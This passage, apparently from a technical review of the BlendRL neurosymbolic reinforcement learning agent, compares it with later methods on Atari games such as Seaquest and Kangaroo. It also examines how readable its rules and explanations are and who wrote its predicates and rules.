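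The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. The retest counted only complete rescues, so an agent that picked up two or three divers and surfaced for air would still score zero. The retest also trained for three times as long with far fewer parallel games, and it gave 20 points for completing a level and 1 point for every other reward, a scheme the original paper does not mention.

The new rewards are probably not the whole explanation. If a rescue counted as completing the level, it was worth as much as 20 successful shots, which should have encouraged rescues. Longer training could have discouraged them. In the original experiments on Seaquest, BlendRL relied mainly on its logic policy early in training and shifted towards the neural policy as it reached stages with more enemies. Another 40 million steps may have increased that shift.

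The blending rules from the original Seaquest agent support the same conclusion. A nearby enemy favors the neural policy with a weight of 0.98, while a visible diver and low oxygen each favor the logic policy with a weight of only 0.02. So if an enemy is close while the oxygen runs out, the logic policy's rule for surfacing gets less control than the neural policy. The logic policy gets a high weight, 1.0, only once all six divers are on board, and an agent that is usually near enemies may never collect them all.

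In a version of Seaquest without enemies, and with the neural policy switched off, agents using BlendRL's hand-written predicates completed rescues at a rate similar to GRAIL's, which was more than 20 per episode. The combination of enemies and a network trained on points seems to stop BlendRL from doing the same in the full game.

### Later comparisons

Later papers have used BlendRL as a baseline for new methods. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) tested how much an agent can learn in 300,000 steps. Their method, RAEL, learns rules directly and queries a human expert in situations where it is least certain, up to three times in Kangaroo and five times in Seaquest. The researchers removed some threats, such as thrown coconuts and missiles, and added a large penalty for failures such as running out of oxygen.

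BlendRL and PPO both had an average return of 0.0 in Kangaroo and Seaquest. NUDGE scored 0.0 in Kangaroo and about 20 in Seaquest, while RAEL scored 55 in Kangaroo and 110 in Seaquest. These returns are not comparable with the scores in the other papers because the games and rewards were different.

The test shows that BlendRL learns slowly, but not how well it plays once trained. With the original paper's settings, 300,000 steps would allow fewer than five rounds of updates, compared with about 305 in full training. BlendRL's failure to earn anything is still a little surprising, since its rules are available from the first step. Sharing control with an untrained network may be enough to push the agent off the route, which would also fit NUDGE's better result in Seaquest.

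Ye and colleagues included BlendRL among the baselines for H²RL, their method that uses rules to help train a network and then discards them. After further training without rules, their agents averaged 131,842 points in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, far more than any baseline, although the Donkey Kong scores varied enormously between runs. In a separate test of their pretraining method, DQN agents reached the top floor of Kangaroo every time. An agent can benefit from rules during training without keeping them, but nobody can read the resulting policy.

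Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) describe another method, NEXUS, in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. It keeps its readable rules but uses them to choose among neural skills such as fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each skill has its own reward, so the network for rescuing divers gets no reward for shooting. This removes the conflict that seems to cause problems for BlendRL in Seaquest, where one network learns from the game's points and competes with the rules for control.

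Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS mainly with neural agents, all of which received lists of objects instead of pixels. In Seaquest, NEXUS scored more points and rescued more divers than those agents. When all threats were removed without retraining, the versions with rules rescued more divers than before, while in Kangaroo the version with fixed rules lost some performance. They used a new implementation of the Atari games and trained for 200 million frames, so their scores are not directly comparable with BlendRL's.

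None of these later tests is fully independent of the group that built BlendRL. The GRAIL, H²RL and NEXUS papers all come from TU Darmstadt, with Delfosse and Kersting among the authors. Fateme Golivand's team is at the University of Texas at Dallas, but Shindo and Kersting are co-authors of its paper. These researchers presumably know how to run BlendRL properly, so they are less likely to have set it up wrong. But three of the four papers use BlendRL as a baseline for a new method to beat, and a weak baseline makes the new method look better.

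## How much of the agent can a person read, and who wrote that part?

Shindo and colleagues wanted BlendRL to be understandable as well as good at games, and they offer several ways to follow its decisions. The simplest is to read the weighted rules, both those that recommend moves and those that set the blending weight β. A plot of β over an episode shows whether the neural or the symbolic policy had more influence at each moment, and the paper includes such plots for 1,000 steps of Kangaroo and Seaquest.

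For a single decision, each policy has an importance map. The logic policy's map shows how much a small change in the truth of each fact, such as "the player is left of ladder 1", would change the probability of an action. For the neural policy, Shindo and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns a neutral image, usually a blank one, into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the network's output along the way. They merge the two maps using β. A language model can also write a short explanation in English.

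The rules are the most reliable of these, because the agent actually computes with them. But they account for an action only as far as the logic policy contributed to it. For an action a, the rules' share follows from the mixing formula:

share = (1 − β) · π_logic(a) / π(a)

In the earlier Kangaroo example with a monkey nearby, β was 0.8. The rules gave "right" a probability of 0.61 and the network gave it 0.10, so the rules contributed 0.122 / 0.202, or about 60%, of the probability of stepping right. They contributed nothing to the probability of punching. β alone would put the rules' share at 20% for both actions, so explanations weighted by β can attribute an action to the wrong policy.

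Shindo and colleagues do not report these shares or the average β of a trained agent. In Seaquest, control shifted towards the network during training, so the rules probably explain less of the agent's behaviour as it improves.

### Reading the Seaquest rules

The trained Seaquest agent has five blending rules:

| Condition | Policy it favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is close by | Neural | 0.98 |
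| A missile is close by | Neural | 0.74 |
| A diver is visible | Logic | 0.02 |
| Oxygen is low | Logic | 0.02 |
| All six divers are on board | Logic | 1.0 |

These rules have an advantage over a plain neural network because a reader can predict from them that β will rise when an enemy approaches and fall when the sixth diver comes on board. A reader can also see how little weight they give low oxygen, which could have been a warning about the missing rescues in the later retest.

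The size of β is harder to predict, because the paper doesn't give the formula that turns the totals for each policy into shares. When oxygen is low and no other condition holds, dividing each total by the sum of the totals would give the logic policy full control, while softmax, which the logic policy uses for actions, would give it only 50.5%. And once the network has control, a reader can't tell from the blending rules whether it will shoot, turn or flee.

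The rules for moving influence the choice of action even less than those in Kangaroo. All six have weights between 0.21 and 0.24, so a completely true rule makes its action only about 1.25 times as likely as an action whose rule is completely false. A reader who took "go up if oxygen is low" as a command would often be wrong about what the agent does.

The names of the conditions can also be misleading. In the printed code, the valuation function for "all six divers are on board" is sigmoid(1 / (6 − n)), where n is the number of divers collected. It gives 1 for six divers, but 0.73 for five and 0.54 for none. If the agent ran this code, the condition always gave the logic policy substantial weight, even when no divers were on board.

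The printed function for "close by" in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong applies a sigmoid to the distance between two objects, so its value rises as they move apart, from 0.5 when they touch to 0.99 at five pixels. This is the opposite of what its name suggests, and may be a printing error or a simplified version of the real code. But in the GRAIL paper, Shindo and colleagues found that BlendRL's function for a nearby enemy in Seaquest gave almost the same value wherever the enemy was. The rule with a weight of 0.98 may therefore depend mostly on whether an enemy is on the screen.

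### Explanations without a test

Shindo and colleagues set out to show that BlendRL can generate faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what actually produced the action. Their evidence is a case study of selected moments in Kangaroo and Seaquest. When the logic policy was in control, its explanations were clear, while the neural maps were very noisy. When the neural policy was in control, the logic explanation still picked out objects but could miss the one that mattered, such as a monkey next to the player. The neural maps highlighted relevant objects then, though they were still noisy.

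Shindo and colleagues take this as a sign that the two policies complement each other. It also means the explanation is weakest when the agent is in danger, because the reader must then rely on a noisy importance map. Delfosse's earlier work on Pong showed how such maps can mislead, and his summary page at TU Darmstadt presents that result under the heading "Heatmaps are not enough".

The explanations in English add less than they seem to. The language model receives a description of the game, a list of true facts and the action taken, and writes a reason for the action. In the Kangaroo example, the facts are that the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor, and the action is "right". The resulting explanation is that the agent moved right to reach the ladder. The prompt doesn't include β or anything from the neural network, so it would be the same if the network had chosen "right"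 for some other reason. In the Donkey Kong example, the explanation adds that the move helps the player avoid obstacles, although the list of facts contains no obstacle.

One way to test faithfulness would be to hide the object an explanation picks out and check whether the agent's action changes. Shindo and colleagues hid objects at random, but they measured only returns and game length.

Delfosse and colleagues also did no user study. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that there is no agreed measure of how interpretable a policy is, but that researchers broadly accept "simulatability", meaning how well a person can work out the agent's action from its state. The paper develops substitute measures that need no human subjects and reports that they lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies.

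Other researchers have tested people directly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning had to infer which action a decision tree would choose in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The study also uses a fidelity score, the percentage of states in which a readable policy and the original agent choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) describes a similar prediction task for Atari games and a second task in which people watch pairs of game clips and rate how much they trust each agent.

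Both methods would suit BlendRL. Researchers could count how often the logic policy's preferred action matches the full agent's, or show people the rules and a Seaquest screen and ask them to predict the next move. Reporting the results separately for moments with and without enemies nearby would be useful, since the rules should help much less when the neural network is in control.

The BlendRL paper gives conflicting accounts of which policy fires in Seaquest. An appendix shows the actions each policy took over 10,000 steps, and its text attributes reactive actions such as "fire" to the logic policy. But the main text assigns shooting to the neural policy, and the printed rules contain no firing action. The labels in the appendix may be swapped, or the agent in this test may have had a different set of rules, since Emunds and colleagues quote a rule for firing when they discuss NUDGE and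 BlendRL.

### Rules that choose skills

Emunds and colleagues argue that BlendRL loses transparency whenever it hands control to the neural policy. An observer can see that the network has taken over but not what its actions are meant to achieve, because it was trained on the game's score and has no readable subgoal.

In NEXUS, where the rules only choose among neural skills, the Seaquest agent surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if neither applies. A person can also read each skill's reward. The surfacing skill, for example, earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills, and the fighting skill earns 1 when the score rises and loses 1 when the player loses a life. A person therefore knows which skill is active, why the agent chose it and what its network learned to do.

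A second version of NEXUS lets several conditions hold at once. If oxygen is low and an enemy is close, the rules permit both surfacing and fighting, and another network picks the one with the higher expected return. This handles conflicts more flexibly, but Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the final choice only partly interpretable.

They also count how much a person would have to read. The NEXUS rules for Seaquest have four branches and four conditions, averaging 3 checks per decision. The NUDGE policy they use for comparison has 16 rules and 46 conditions, averaging 23.56 checks. Some of the difference is because the NUDGE rules also cover aiming, firing and evading, which NEXUS leaves to its networks. By the same count, BlendRL's printed Seaquest policy has 11 rules and 15 conditions, including the blending rules. NEXUS has not had a user study either.

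Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that BlendRL's neural part is less interpretable. They keep it because it helps the agent in situations that its symbols don't cover. NUDGE's very low score in Seaquest with the same rules supports that reasoning.

Results from Emunds and colleagues also offer BlendRL some support. Their BlendRL agents collected an average of 15.8 divers in the normal version of Seaquest, compared with 12.4 for NEXUS with fixed rules. Without threats, the averages were 55.6 and 41.0. These are individual divers, so the result doesn't conflict with the lack of complete six-diver rescues in the GRAIL tests. BlendRL's results varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 43.0 in the version without threats. Emunds and colleagues attribute its performance in the simplified games largely to hard-coded rules and valuation functions, which they say take much more work to write than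 the NEXUS rules.

### From English instructions to logic

In the original paper, Shindo and colleagues say that using GPT-4o removes the need for an expert to write the rules. GPT-4o wrote them in logical form, but the prompts already contained the strategy in English.

The prompt for the rules begins with the required format and five examples from NUDGE's key-and-door game, followed by instructions for the new game. One instruction for Kangaroo is to go right to the ladder if the player is to its left and on the same level. GPT-4o only had to translate this into a rule with the conditions "left of" and "same floor".

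The prompts for the blending rules were just as specific. For Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues asked GPT-4o for rules that use the neural agent if a monkey or coconut is close by and the logic agent if nothing is around the player. So people decided when each policy should take over, and training adjusted the strength of those preferences.

Shindo and colleagues tested how much the examples in the prompt mattered, with ten attempts per game. GPT-4o produced the right rules every time with the five NUDGE examples, and also with three deliberately poor ones, such as going right when an enemy gets close. With one poor example, it succeeded in 90% of attempts in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, but 10% in Seaquest. With no examples, it failed every time in all three games.

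The failures printed for Seaquest are mostly syntax errors. GPT-4o still wrote rules for going up to a diver or surfacing with a full load, but it nested the conditions in ways the format doesn't allow. Shindo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o learns the structure of a rule from the examples, but not the strategy for a game. The strategy came from the English instructions, which they kept the same throughout. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o can reliably translate a strategy into rules, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can devise one.

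Some of the printed rules also go beyond the printed prompts. The Seaquest instructions don't cover surfacing for air, yet the agent has a rule for it. The blending instructions cover only sharks, missiles and empty surroundings, while the agent's blending rules also include oxygen and divers. GPT-4o may have added these, or the authors may have used other prompts or edited the result.

Shindo and colleagues left punching, shooting and jumping out of the instructions for the rules, but included them in separate prompts that asked GPT-4o to propose predicates. In those prompts, they told GPT-4o that the player must "dodge or fire" monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot or dodge enemy submarines in Seaquest, and jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. Delfosse's summary that the model "does not know that it can shoot enemies" is therefore too strong. The printed rules leave these actions out, so the network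 still had to learn them from play, but the blending instructions helped by giving the network more control in the situations where it needed those actions.

### Who defined "left of"?

A rule is only as readable as its predicates, and the group has given two accounts of who wrote the predicates' valuation functions. The BlendRL paper labels its printed code "generated by LLMs". The GRAIL paper, by Shindo and colleagues, including three of the four BlendRL authors, describes BlendRL's functions as hand-crafted by human experts. The instructions for BlendRL's code fit the second account better, because Shindo and colleagues tell anyone adding a new game to define each valuation function in Python, along with the code that extracts objects and maps rules to joystick actions.

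GRAIL replaces these functions with small neural networks. Each one takes the horizontal and vertical distance between the player and an object, scaled to screen size, and outputs a degree of truth. Training on rewards alone could give a predicate the wrong meaning, for example by swapping "left" and "right". So a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes a generic version of each predicate to guide the learning.

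During training, GRAIL compares the learned and generic versions at 2,401 points on a 49 by 49 grid and penalises disagreement. If the generic version gives 0.9 at some point, a learned value of 0.1 costs 2.08 there and a value of 0.9 costs 0.33. The full loss is:

L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_CA

L_CA is the average penalty, c sets its strength, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. With γ = 1, the penalty fades to zero by the end, and with γ = 0 it stays constant. The agent can therefore start from the ordinary meaning of "left of" and adapt it to the game. In Kangaroo, it has to learn that a ladder on another floor doesn't count.

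The agent first learns the predicates in a game without enemies, with the neural policy switched off and the rule weights fixed. GRAIL then freezes the predicates and trains the neural policy and blending module in the full game. The table shows average returns from the first stage.

| Valuation functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by GPT-4o, unrefined | 1,112 | 783 |
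| Written by Claude, unrefined | 910 | 559 |
| Learned with guidance from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| Learned with guidance from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| Learned without guidance | 1,280 | 953 |

In Kangaroo, the unrefined functions from the language models earned less than a third of the return of the expert ones, but learning with guidance brought the return close to the expert level. Shindo and colleagues credit the expert results to the BlendRL paper, but its tables don't include the expert score of 3,683 or any test of the logic policy alone without enemies. The score may come from a new run with BlendRL's functions.

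These results make it unlikely that BlendRL used GPT-4o's first drafts unchanged. The printed function for "left of" checks that the player and the ladder are on the same level, a kind of detail the generic versions lacked. Perhaps GPT-4o wrote the code with much more specific guidance, or people revised it, in which case both descriptions would be partly true. Emunds and colleagues are more open in the NEXUS paper, where they list their changes to GPT-4o's output, such as reducing the Seaquest skills from four to three and defining "close" as within 40 pixels.

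Learned predicates can also go wrong while the rules that use them stay the same. In some GRAIL agents, "left of ladder" was true for a ladder on a different floor, and "on ladder" was biased towards the top floor, probably because of the large reward there. Shindo and colleagues found that such errors typically arise when the guidance is too weak. These agents could still score reasonably well, so the errors don't always show up in the returns.
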